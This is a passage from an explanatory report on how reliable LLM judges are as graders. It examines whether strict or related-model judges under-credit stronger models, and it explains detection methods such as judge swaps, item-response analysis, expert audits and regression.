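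On the other exam, in machine learning, the same harsh instruction made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Most of those seven had been over-marking with the neutral prompt, and the harsh instruction offset part of that. The same judge can also be too strict on one exam and too generous on another. With a neutral prompt, on a sample of students from each exam, Llama-3.1-8B gave an average of 19.8 on the vision exam, where human graders gave 25.3, and 40.5 on the machine-learning exam, where human graders gave 30.9.

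The leading commercial models stayed usable, although they also lost accuracy. GPT-5.5's average error on the vision exam rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points, and Claude Opus 5's rose from 3.54 to 5.17. Light training on about 3,900 examples marked by people almost eliminated the effect of the harsh wording on five small open models.

This kind of strictness takes more marks from good work even when the judge treats all work alike, because good work has more marks to lose. To support the claim that strict graders under-credit stronger models, though, the study would have to show judges failing correct work because it was unusual. The judges read the code without running it, and Habibullah and colleagues say they didn't measure how often the judges marked valid but unconventional code as broken.

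### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers, or those of related models, above equally good answers from elsewhere. It can occur even when the judge doesn't recognise its own work. A language model assigns relatively high probability to text in its own style, so if it gives higher marks to more probable text, it will favour its own answers.

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. To rule this out, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers constructed to be equally good, so that any consistent preference was bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that the more capable models were no less biased, and by some comparisons were more biased. Replacing an old judge with a stronger one may therefore fix errors of knowledge without reducing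 this bias. Having judges score several aspects of an answer separately reduced it by about 31.5% on average.

Self-preference is evidence against the claim when the judge and the strongest model come from the same developer, since the strong model then gets more credit than it deserves. Developers often choose one of their own best models as the judge. But the bias depends on whether the judge is related to the model, not on how strong the model is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and all eight favoured their own, including those whose answers were among the weakest. A strong model is therefore at a disadvantage when a rival's model is the judge, as when the Qwen judge in an earlier example put a small Qwen model above a better Llama model.

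On average, a judge in the medical study ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had average ranks of 4.30, 4.39 and 4.62, a spread of only about a third of a position, so the choice of judge could easily decide which of them came first.

Other studies find little or none of this bias. Gonzalez and colleagues found that being from the same family changed a proof's score by between −0.014 and +0.033, after accounting for the experts' marks and each judge's general strictness. In Lin's study, judges from both families gave Sonnet 5's answers slightly higher marks, the Luna judges by 0.012 and the others by 0.003. The findings may differ partly because some are measured in scores and others in ranks, and a tiny difference in score can move an answer by a whole rank when several are nearly tied.

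### Which results conflict

The studies with new tests of graded answers differ in ways that matter for the claim:

| Study | What the judge received | Who wrote the answers | Human marks | Error rates for each answering model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | Official answer and criteria, where published | Two models at three effort levels | No | No |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | Expert-refined rubric | Five models | Yes | No, only for each judge |
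| Karp and colleagues | Criteria and correct analysis | Three models, one judgment each | Yes | No, only total scores |
| Mao and colleagues | Reference solution and rubric | Students and small models | Yes | No |
| Habibullah and colleagues | Reference solution and rubric | Students | Yes | Not applicable |

Some studies seem to contradict each other only because their designs differ. Kim and colleagues found that judges underrate models stronger than themselves, but they used the judge's own answers as the key. Lin's judges usually had the official key. Both results fit the view that gaps in a judge's knowledge matter mainly when it isn't given the answer.

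A judge that is far too lenient overall can still reject about as large a share of correct answers as a strict one. The audit of Korean fire-safety answers found a judge that was too strict, and the study of university proofs found judges that were too lenient, but their false rejection rates were similar, at 15% for the Korean judge and up to 12.3% for the proof judges. Their false acceptance rates differed much more, at 3% in the Korean audit and at least 38% for the proofs.

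Studies disagree about whether a rubric makes judges interchangeable. Lin found that it nearly does, but the proof judges' pass rates on identical work ranged from 72% to 90%, and GPT-4o made serious errors on the Polish exam even with the correct analysis in front of it. The type of task probably explains much of this disagreement. A short exam answer either matches the key or doesn't, but a proof or a legal judgment can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning, which the judge has to notice. Lin's judges were also newer and all fairly capable, and Lin leaves open how weak a judge can be before it stops applying a rubric properly.

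Whether a reference answer removes self-preference is also unsettled. Lin's results suggest that it can, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found the bias both with and without references. Supplying a reference usually changed the size of the bias.

The studies with human marks are strong evidence against the claim that judges are generally too strict. But none of them reports a false rejection rate for each answering model, so they don't show whether the correct answers that judges reject come disproportionately from stronger models. These rates could be calculated for the university proofs, because Gonzalez and colleagues have released the experts' scores and the judges' verdicts. Gemini 3.0 Pro alone wrote about 235 proofs that the experts passed. Splitting DeepSeek-V3's 12.3% false rejection rate by the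 model that wrote each proof would show whether it rejected correct proofs more often when they came from stronger models.

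## Signs of mismatch that need no expert labels

Calculating a false rejection rate for each model is slow and expensive because an expert has to decide which answers are correct. Evaluators can look for signs of a mismatch more cheaply by changing the judge, its instructions or the answer being graded, or by searching existing scores for odd patterns. Nearly all of these tests compare verdicts only with other verdicts, so they can show where a mismatch might be but can't prove one.

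### Swapping the judge

A weaker and a stronger judge mark the same saved answers from a weaker and a stronger model. The gap is the stronger model's score minus the weaker model's, and the evaluator compares it under the two judges:

change in gap = gap under the stronger judge − gap under the weaker judge

If the weaker judge marks correct answers wrong because it can't follow them, the gap between the two models' scores should widen under the stronger judge. Harshness that takes the same number of points from both models doesn't change the gap.

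The gap also widens if the weaker judge makes more errors on all models alike, because those errors pull the models' scores together. In the invented example below, the stronger judge makes no mistakes. The weaker judge accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, except in the last column, where it rejects 20% of the strong model's correct answers.

| | Stronger judge | Weaker judge, even-handed | Weaker judge, with mismatch |
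|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30 | 34 | 34 |
| Middle model | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Strong model | 90 | 82 | 73 |
| Gap, strong minus weak | 60 | 48 | 39 |

The change in gap is 12 points without a mismatch and 21 points with one, so a wider gap alone is weak evidence of mismatch. The middle model's scores help distinguish the two cases. If both judges treat every model alike, a graph of one judge's scores against the other's is a straight line. Both 30-point steps between models shrink to 24 in the even-handed column, but in the mismatch column the lower step shrinks to 24 and the upper one to 15, which bends the line. This bend is a better sign of mismatch than a wider gap, although it can also appear if the weaker judge accepts wrong answers at different rates for different models.

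In published tests, replacing one judge model with another has mostly changed scores very little. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded answers to cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then regraded nine models' answers on 22 of those tasks. The judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points. But both judges are capable models, and at least one of the tasks uses true-or-false questions, which leave little room for disagreement.

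*PANINI-DR* (2026), which presents a research system, comes closer to the test described here. It graded five systems' answers to 150 questions with the low-cost GPT-5.6 Luna, then again with the more capable GPT-5.6 Terra. Four systems received identical verdicts on every question. The fifth, which was the best, went from 110 correct answers to 111. A mismatch would change the score in this direction, but a difference of one answer could easily be due to chance.

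Many benchmark developers report only whether the ranking stays the same when the judge is changed. In *TutorCaseBench* (2026), three judges ranked 11 models almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.97. A mismatch could still exist, since all three columns in the invented table rank the models in the same order. *K-Bench* (2026) also found that three judges agreed closely on order, though their average scores differed by up to a full point, and it warns that a panel can be reliably wrong about the level of scores.

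### A screening study with five judges

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used a similar subtraction to look for self-preference. They wanted to narrow down the choice of judge before asking experts to grade anything, and they tried the method on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models as coaches, one Qwen and one Granite, and had each respond to 200 new scenarios. Five judges scored the responses on seven measures, such as correctness and safety.

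The judges differed much more in severity than in which coach they rated higher. The Granite coach's average correctness score ranged from 0.730 to 0.950 depending on the judge, but no judge scored the two coaches more than 0.036 apart. To test whether a Qwen judge favored the Qwen coach, the researchers compared the gap between the coaches' scores under that judge with the gap under Gemma, a judge from neither coach's model family. A Qwen judge that rated the Qwen coach higher relative to the Granite coach than Gemma did would suggest favoritism.

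| Qwen coach minus Granite coach | Qwen judge | Gemma judge | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −0.036 | +0.015 | −0.050 (−0.085 to −0.016) |
| Instruction following | −0.010 | −0.025 | +0.015 (−0.052 to +0.084) |
| Safety | +0.024 | +0.014 | +0.010 (−0.024 to +0.045) |

DeShong and colleagues counted a difference as bias only if it went in the predicted direction and its interval excluded zero. By that standard, neither the Qwen judge nor a Granite judge showed bias on any of the seven measures. The only difference whose interval excluded zero went in the opposite direction, with the Qwen judge relatively harsh on the Qwen coach's correctness.

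Evaluators could test for mismatch in the same way, with a strong and a weak model in place of the two families. This study can't provide that test because its coaches are the same size and the judges couldn't reliably separate them. The method can also easily miss a small effect. Even with 200 responses per coach, the interval for instruction following runs from −0.052 to +0.084, and DeShong and colleagues stress that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that none exists.

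### Changing the strictness

Another test has the same judge grade the same answers twice, once with strict instructions and once with tolerant ones. For each model, the evaluator counts the answers that fail under the strict instructions but pass under the tolerant ones. If there is a mismatch, the strong model would gain more than it would if the change treated all models even-handedly.

But a change that treats all models equally can also raise strong models' scores more, because they have more correct answers to recover. With three or more models, evaluators can again check whether the two sets of scores lie on a straight line.

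The evaluator also has to confirm that the instructions have an effect. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four judges classified items as safe or unsafe under a strict and a lenient policy. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes went in the expected direction. But when Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric for university proofs, its average distance from the experts' scores rose only from 0.13 to 0.14. If scores barely change, the judge may not be applying the stricter standard.

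The wording of the instruction also affects marks. Habibullah and colleagues found that GLM-4-32B's marks on one university exam were on average 9.4 points too low with their "strict" prompt, 2.3 points too low with an "exacting" one, and almost exactly right with a "rigorous" one. Prompt length can have a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although their accuracy stayed about the same. A fair test therefore needs several wordings of each instruction, all of similar length.

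Switching from text matching to a judge is a more drastic change in strictness. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, applied both to the same answers from 12 models to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. The judge was Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to any of the 12. It marked every type of question except yes-or-no ones, which kept their original marks. Three models moved as follows:

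| | Text matching | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.8% (6th) | 87.2% (12th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (tied 7th) |

The correlation between the two graders' rankings was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 12 models. If both graders had treated every model alike, both would have kept the models in their true order, apart from chance, so at least one grader almost certainly treated some models differently from others.

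The text match probably causes much of the mismatch. One of its rules accepts an answer if it contains exactly the same numbers as the reference, so extra numbers from a calculation can make a correct answer fail. The prompt for numerical questions asked models to show their calculations. The text match also rejected eight of a human annotator's 44 numerical answers, and a review found that all eight were equivalent to the reference.

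A four-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro under text matching, which looks like a mismatch. But the results don't show a steady trend with ability, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, another capable model, came first. The models also had different limits on answer length, and the judge, Phi-4-mini, is a small model that makes mistakes of its own. Pall tested whether longer answers were more likely to fail the text match but pass the judge, and found no such effect after accounting for the model and the type of question.

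Pall's results also show why the tolerant grader should mark every answer, including those the strict grader passed. When an answer counted as correct if either grader accepted it, the DeepSeek model went from last place to a tie for first. Under this rule, as in the first re-marking of CORE-Bench, scores could only rise, and those of the models with the most rejections could rise the most.

### Adding a true condition

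To test directly whether qualifications cause the rejections, an evaluator can take plain answers known to be correct, add a true condition to each, and count how many verdicts change. As a control, the evaluator can add a false condition instead, because a good judge should reject those answers. Swapping the judge or changing its strictness does not show whether qualifications are the cause.

Suppose the question is at what temperature water boils, and the reference answer is "100 °C". The qualified version could be "100 °C at sea level, and less on a high mountain". The control would be "100 °C at sea level, and more on a high mountain". The two have nearly the same length and tone, so a judge that treats them differently must be responding to the content. A fourth version with a true but irrelevant sentence shows whether extra text alone causes failures. The results for 100 such questions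 might be:

| Version of the answer | Passed |
|---|---|
| Plain | 98 |
| With an irrelevant true sentence | 97 |
| With a true condition | 80 |
| With a false condition | 35 |

In this invented example, answers with true conditions get 17 fewer passes than answers with irrelevant sentences. The judge distinguishes true conditions from false ones, but it still rejects many correct answers. Passing 80 answers in both of the last two rows would mean it was penalizing conditions whether or not they were true, and passing 97 in both would mean it was ignoring them.

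To connect this result to a mismatch, the evaluator also has to count how often each model qualifies its correct answers.

In this test, an evaluator without an expert can use only conditions that are easy to verify, and the judge can probably verify those too. The judge may reject many more answers whose exceptions only a specialist would recognize, such as the one about kidney failure and drug X. An added sentence may also fit less naturally into the answer than a condition the model wrote itself.

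### Questions that stronger models fail

Exam designers have long looked for faulty questions by checking whether good students get them wrong. They usually measure this with the item-total correlation, which is the correlation between the result on one question and the total score across everyone who took the test. It should be positive for a sound question.

Suppose five models have total scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80. If only the top three pass a question, its item-total correlation is 0.87. If only the bottom three pass, the correlation is −0.87, and the evaluator should check that question's answer key and grading.

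Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that the correlation must be positive if the total score contains all the information the results give about a model's ability. They used a related measure, the correlation between pairs of questions, to pick 50 suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, reviewers confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50.

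Some of those flaws are false rejections caused by strict checks. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it failed models that used the same format as the prices in the question. Truong and colleagues also found faults in about 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions, and more than 90% of those faults were in the grading.

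Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, test more directly whether stronger models do worse on a question. They describe a model's chance of choosing the official answer with a standard formula from educational testing:

chance = c + (d − c) × S(a × (ability − b))

Here S is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The weakest models have a chance close to c and the strongest a chance close to d. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d set to 1, so the strongest models should be right, and once with d set to 0, so they should be wrong. Land and Bikel flag the question if the second version fits better.

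This method flagged 874 of 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks, using 114 models. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong official answer. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the official answer, reached 91.5%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because GPT-5.4 decided which official answers were wrong, based on the judgments of other strong models. If those models make the same mistake, the check will usually repeat it.

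All seven benchmarks ask models to choose between given options, so Land and Bikel's method found mistakes in the answer keys and not in the marking of free text. It still found a problem similar to literal grading. In four of the benchmarks, the model has to pick the better reply to a request. One set of 112 such questions used short programs to decide which reply obeyed a precise instruction, and the method flagged 21% of that set, compared with less than 1% of ordinary mathematics questions. Land and Bikel found that mechanical rules often favored a reply that met the letter of an instruction over one that better served its purpose.

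Both methods need many different models. Of Land and Bikel's 100 most suspicious questions, 98% had wrong official answers when they used all 114 models, but only 71% did when they used seven. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

A strong model can also fail a sound question. Land and Bikel describe cases where weak models guess almost at random while strong ones all choose the same plausible wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong answer key. On any benchmark, stronger models normally do worse than weaker ones on some questions. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a set of results as usable if this happens in no more than 30% of the question-by-question comparisons. Even when a question is faulty, the pattern doesn't show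 what is wrong with it. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, list four possibilities: a wrong key, bad grading, ambiguous wording, or a question that tests something other than the intended skill.

A more serious limitation of these methods is that they only find questions that behave differently from the rest of the benchmark, so they can miss a mismatch that affects every question similarly. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of a strong model's correct answers on every question, the model's total falls, but it still does better than weak models on each question, so every item-total correlation stays positive.

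### Comparing models of equal ability

Differential item functioning occurs when two groups of equal ability have different chances of passing a question. Test designers use it to check for unfairness, for instance when a mathematics problem depends on a sport that only one group knows well. A common method is to fit this formula to the results for each question:

log-odds of passing = constant + effect of ability + effect of group

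The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. A group effect clearly different from zero means the question favors one group even after accounting for ability.

Strong and weak models are a poor choice for the two groups, because the formula then has to separate the effect of ability from the effect of a group defined by ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) grouped students this way, splitting them at the median ability. For one question, it reported a group effect of 76.6 log-odds in favor of the abler students, which would multiply their odds of passing by more than 10³³. An effect this large usually means that the formula could separate passes from failures almost perfectly, so there was no stable estimate.

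Grouping models by how often they qualify their answers would work better. If models that frequently qualify their answers pass a question less often than equally able models that rarely qualify theirs, the grading of that question may be too literal. The comparison still depends on a fair measure of ability. If the grader penalizes qualifications throughout the benchmark, models that frequently use them will have lower total scores and seem less able than they are.

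Differential functioning is too common to prove a fault. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared results on translated questions with results on the English originals. On average, 48.3% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark and 31.8% of those in MMLU worked differently in translation. In school tests, *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) found that many of the words linked to differential functioning reflect small sub-topics that the test designers included on purpose. Similarly, if models that often qualify their answers are also worse at pharmacology, a pharmacology question could show a difference between groups even with perfect grading.

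Educational testing also models graders' severity. The many-facet Rasch model, from 1989, treats a mark as depending on the student's ability, the question's difficulty and the grader's severity. Versions of it usually assume that each grader is equally severe with everyone, which *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) calls potentially unrealistic when graders are biased for or against particular people. A grader-capability mismatch is such a bias, because the grader's severity rises with the ability of the model being graded. Fitting a version that lets severity vary with ability to several judges' scores could reveal that one judge's severity rises faster than another's, much as the 4.3% interaction in Lin's study captured judges that were unusually harsh on particular answers. It can't reveal a bias that all the judges share.

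### Answers whose marks are known in advance

Evaluators can check a grader without experts by submitting, along with the models' answers, some answers whose correct mark is already known. The reference answer should earn full marks, and an empty answer should earn none. If the reference answer fails, either the grader wrongly rejected it or the answer doesn't meet its own rubric.

Passing this test is weak evidence that there is no mismatch, because the answer is identical to the key. The test is more informative if the judge marks the reference answer without seeing the key, because a failure then shows that the judge can't recognize a correct answer by itself. In Lin's study, the official answers averaged 0.990 of full marks when the judges had the key and 0.957 when they didn't. An empty sheet scored zero in all 432 gradings of the main experiment.

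Obviously defective answers can be used to check a judge, since it should score them low. In DeShong and colleagues' study, 35 of the Qwen coach's responses ran on until they hit the length limit, and nearly all of these ended in repeated, unrelated or made-up text. The Granite judge gave the 35 responses an average of 0.936 for correctness, compared with 0.935 for the normal ones. GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly higher than the normal ones for completeness, at 0.807 compared with 0.781. A judge that misses defects like these is unlikely to judge subtler differences reliably.

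### Tasks that no attempt passes

For agents, an evaluator can run each task many times and look for tasks the agent never passes. Anthropic advises treating such tasks as probably broken when a leading model fails many attempts, such as 100. A model with a 3% chance of passing each attempt would fail 100 independent attempts about 5% of the time. Failing all 100 therefore suggests that the true pass rate is below 3%, but it doesn't explain why the rate is so low.

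The next step is to submit a reference solution known to work. If it fails, the task or the grader needs fixing. If it passes, the task may just be very hard, or the grader may accept only solutions that closely resemble the reference, as with the unit tests that required a particular function name.

A check that no model can pass tends to hurt stronger models more, but if every model scores zero, the scores can't show which ones solved the task. The item-total correlation can't be calculated either, because all the results are the same. Before fitting their formula, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 questions on which every generative model gave the same answer. Most were questions that all the models got right, and Land and Bikel treated the few that all of them got wrong as a separate warning sign.

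### Two explanations for the same verdicts

In the judge-swap example with a mismatch, the stronger judge passes 17 more of the strong model's answers than the weaker judge does. The example assumed that the stronger judge makes no mistakes, but a real evaluator wouldn't know whether that was true. If the stronger judge shares some of the strong model's misconceptions, as accurate models often do, several of the 17 answers could be wrong, and the weaker judge would have been right to fail them. The scores would be the same in both cases. Two judges with similar training may also reject the same correct answers, and then a swap shows no change despite the mismatch.

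DeShong and colleagues had this problem when their judges looked for invented facts. GPT-6.1 Sol reported them in 39% of the Qwen coach's responses and 21.5% of the Granite coach's, a gap five times as large as any other judge found. For 39 responses, it was the only one of the five judges to report an invented fact. It may have caught errors that the others missed, or penalized acceptable statements, mostly from one coach. The judges' scores can't show which, so DeShong and colleagues plan to include those 39 responses when experts review the judges.

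## Measuring false rejections by expert audit

In an expert audit, people who know the subject re-mark a sample of graded answers without seeing the model's name or the grader's verdict. Their marks settle disagreements between judges and provide a direct measure of each model's false rejection rate.

### Drawing the sample

The evaluator needs answers from a weaker and a stronger model to the same questions, with one grader's verdict on each answer. The audit then has five steps:

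1. For each model, draw one random sample from the rejected answers and another from the accepted ones.
2. Remove the models' names and the verdicts, and shuffle all the samples together.
3. Have two experts independently mark every answer as correct, incorrect or unsure.
4. Have the experts discuss the answers they marked differently, still without seeing the verdicts.
5. Scale the results up to each model's full set of answers.

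*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of keyword search, followed much of this procedure. Two people marked 125 shuffled answers without knowing why each one was in the sample. Before seeing the automated grades, they discussed the 22 answers they had marked differently.

Experts who see a suggested mark may go along with it. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), the reviewer couldn't see the automated grades, but ChatGPT proposed a label for each of the 150 answers. The paper acknowledges that this isn't the same as two people marking independently. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, engineers judged each task themselves before seeing the automated analysis.

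The experts also need to agree on the standard. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) used a strict judge that had to give partly correct answers zero, and a human auditor disagreed with it on one of 60 answers. The paper attributes such disagreements to long, partly correct answers that a person might want to give some credit. To test for false rejections, experts should decide whether an answer is correct, even if the rubric would give it zero.

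### An example with two models

Suppose a grader has marked 1,000 answers from each of two models, and experts review 100 rejected and 100 accepted answers from each.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the grader rejected | 250 | 500 |
| Correct, out of 100 rejected answers reviewed | 40 | 6 |
| Answers the grader accepted | 750 | 500 |
| Wrong, out of 100 accepted answers reviewed | 4 | 6 |
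| Estimated correct answers rejected | 100 | 30 |
| Estimated wrong answers accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Recorded score | 75% | 50% |
| Estimated true score | 82% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 12% | 6% |

For the stronger model, 100 of the 250 rejected answers (40%) and 720 of the 750 accepted answers (96%) are correct. The grader therefore rejected 100 of 820 correct answers, or about 12%. For the weaker model, 470 accepted answers and 30 rejected answers are correct, so the rate is 6%. At that rate, the grader would have rejected about 49 of the stronger model's correct answers. The difference in rates accounts for the other 51 rejections, which lower the stronger model's score by about five points.

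The scaling step matters because the audit deliberately includes a large share of rejected answers. Among the stronger model's 200 reviewed answers, 136 are correct and the grader rejected 40 of those, which would suggest a false rejection rate of 29%. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, set out the standard correction, which weights each group's result by the group's size:

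true score = share rejected × share of reviewed rejections that are correct + share accepted × share of reviewed acceptances that are correct

For the stronger model, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.82. It is unbiased if the evaluator samples at random within each group.

### Why experts must check accepted answers too

Re-marking only the rejected answers can only raise scores, because wrongly accepted answers are never checked. In the example, it would raise the stronger model's score to 85%, which is three points too high, and the weaker model's to 53%, even though its recorded score was already correct. The first re-marking of CORE-Bench had the same limitation.

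*VisualNeedle* (2026), a test in which models find small details in crowded images, shows how much an audit can miss if it checks only rejected answers. Its grader first looks for an exact match with the reference answer, then has Gemini 3.1 Pro judge any answer that fails. Three people re-marked all 1,800 answers from six runs. They found three correct answers that the grader had rejected and 61 wrong ones it had accepted. Correcting only the wrongly rejected answers would have raised the average score by 0.2 points, while correcting both kinds of error lowered it by 3.2 points.

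This audit is also one of the few that report enough data to calculate both error rates for each model. The counts below follow from the scores and agreement rates for each run of 300 questions.

| Run | Correct answers | Of these, rejected | Wrong answers | Of these, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 86 | 0 | 214 | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 102 | 0 | 198 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 129 | 0 | 171 | 12 |
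| Gemini 3 Pro | 160 | 0 | 140 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 157 | 0 | 143 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra run | 159 | 3 | 141 | 3 |

All three false rejections came from one of the strongest models, but its other run had none, so they don't indicate a trend. The grader rejected less than 2% of correct answers in every run, so any mismatch on questions like these would be small. But the answers are usually a few words long, so models have little reason to qualify them. In the one false rejection that *VisualNeedle* prints, the model read four characters on an object where the reference answer had two.

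Two audits of SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, reached opposite conclusions partly because one looked mainly at solutions that passed the tests and the other mainly at solutions that failed. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR had four maintainers of the original software projects review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed. After METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, their approval rate was about 24 points below the benchmark score. OpenAI's audit started from failures and found mostly over-strict tests.

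METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they found a valid change for only one task. With so few cases, the share of tasks with a wrongly rejected change could be anywhere from almost zero to about 19%. METR notes that the sample is too small to estimate rates for each model.

### How many answers to review

The number of answers needed depends on how large a difference the audit should be able to detect. A standard formula gives the number of correct answers needed from each model:

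n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' false rejection rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). Telling a 5% rate from a 15% rate takes 137 answers per model by this formula, or 140 by a slightly more exact version. Telling 5% from 10% takes about 430.

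To find 140 correct answers per model in a simple random sample, experts have to review more than 140, because some answers will be wrong. They would need to review about 170 answers from a model that is right 82% of the time and 280 from one that is right half the time. If two experts mark every answer, that comes to about 900 marks.

Sampling rejected and accepted answers separately can reduce the experts' work. In the two-model example, it measures the stronger model's false rejection rate about twice as precisely as a simple random sample of 200 would, because the experts see 100 of its 250 rejections instead of about 50. It hardly helps for the weaker model, since about half of a random sample would already be rejections. The gap between the two false rejection rates is about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 11. The audit therefore gives reasonable evidence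 of a mismatch but only a rough estimate of its size.

Auditing the same number of answers from each group is a poor way to estimate the overall score when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's exam answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 expert marks, the typical error in the estimated score was 4.6 points when they split the marks equally among the groups and 2.5 points when they split them in proportion to group size.

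Many published audits are too small to compare models. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), two security researchers re-graded 50 software flaws reported by five methods. Both researchers disagreed with the automated judge on the same two flaws, which it had wrongly rejected. Two errors are too few to tell whether the judge wrongly rejects flaws from some methods more often than from others.

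An audit takes less expert time if experts check only the answers on which two judges disagree. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, did this for a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems and found that the older judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements. This is strong evidence that the older judge needed replacing, but the method can't measure a false rejection rate, because experts never see the correct answers that both judges rejected.

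### Testing for mismatch with a regression

With more than two models or graders, a regression can use all the marks at once. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a family of such regressions, called generalised linear models, and demonstrate them on simulated data. For right-or-wrong marks, the relevant one has this form:

log-odds of passing = constant + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

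The grader effect measures how lenient each grader is overall, and the model effect measures how good each model's answers are. The grader-by-model effect measures whether a grader scores a model higher or lower than these two effects predict. Dubois and colleagues use it to look for self-preference. To compare an automated grader with experts, an evaluator can enter the experts as one grader and the automated grader as another. A negative grader-by-model effect for the automated grader and the stronger model would suggest that the grader under-credits that model.

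But a grader that treats all models alike can also produce a negative effect. With both error rates at 5%, the grader in the first section changed a weak model's score from 30% to 32% and a strong model's from 90% to 86%. That raises the weak model's odds of passing by about 10% and lowers the strong model's by about 32%, so the regression would show a negative effect even with no mismatch.

The solution is to include only answers that the experts marked correct, and to predict which of them the automated grader rejects:

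log-odds of rejecting a correct answer = constant + model effect

In the two-model example, the odds of rejection are 100 to 720 for the stronger model and 30 to 470 for the weaker one, a ratio of 2.2. The evaluator has to weight each reviewed answer by the number of answers it represents. Without weights, the ratio would be 6.5, because the experts reviewed a larger share of the stronger model's rejections than of its accepted answers. If several automated graders marked the same answers, adding a grader effect and a grader-by-model effect to this regression would show whether the mismatch is worse under some graders than others.

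The evaluator can then add possible causes:

log-odds of rejecting a correct answer = constant + model effect + effect of each qualification + effect of length + question effect

In the earlier example of a judge that was harsher on qualified answers, the false rejection rates were 4.8% for the weaker model and 13.2% for the stronger one, which qualified more of its answers. A regression with the model as its only predictor would put the stronger model's odds of false rejection at three times the weaker model's. Once the regression accounts for qualifications, the ratio falls to 1, because the judge's false rejection rate for each kind of answer, plain or qualified, is the same for both models. If the ratio stayed near 3, the evaluator would have to look for another cause.

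The regression should include answer length because qualified answers tend to be longer, and a grader might penalise length itself. The question effect limits the comparison to answers to the same question, so a faulty reference answer to a difficult question can't be mistaken for bias against the stronger model. Whoever counts the qualifications shouldn't know the verdicts, or they may look harder for qualifications in rejected answers.

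This analysis needs a much larger audit. With 140 correct answers per model and false rejection rates of 5% and 15%, the audit would yield only 28 false rejections, too few to separate several causes. Even a large audit can show only that qualified answers are rejected more often, and the cause could be some other difference between qualified and plain answers. Adding true conditions to plain answers, as described earlier, is a better way to test whether the qualifications cause the rejections.

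A regression can also support the conclusion that any mismatch is too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which effects are negligible, and give 0.18 log-odds in either direction as a common threshold. For a false rejection rate of 6%, that covers roughly 5% to 7%. If the whole interval for the model effect lies between -0.18 and 0.18 log-odds, the grader treats the models equally for practical purposes.

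### What one agreement figure leaves out

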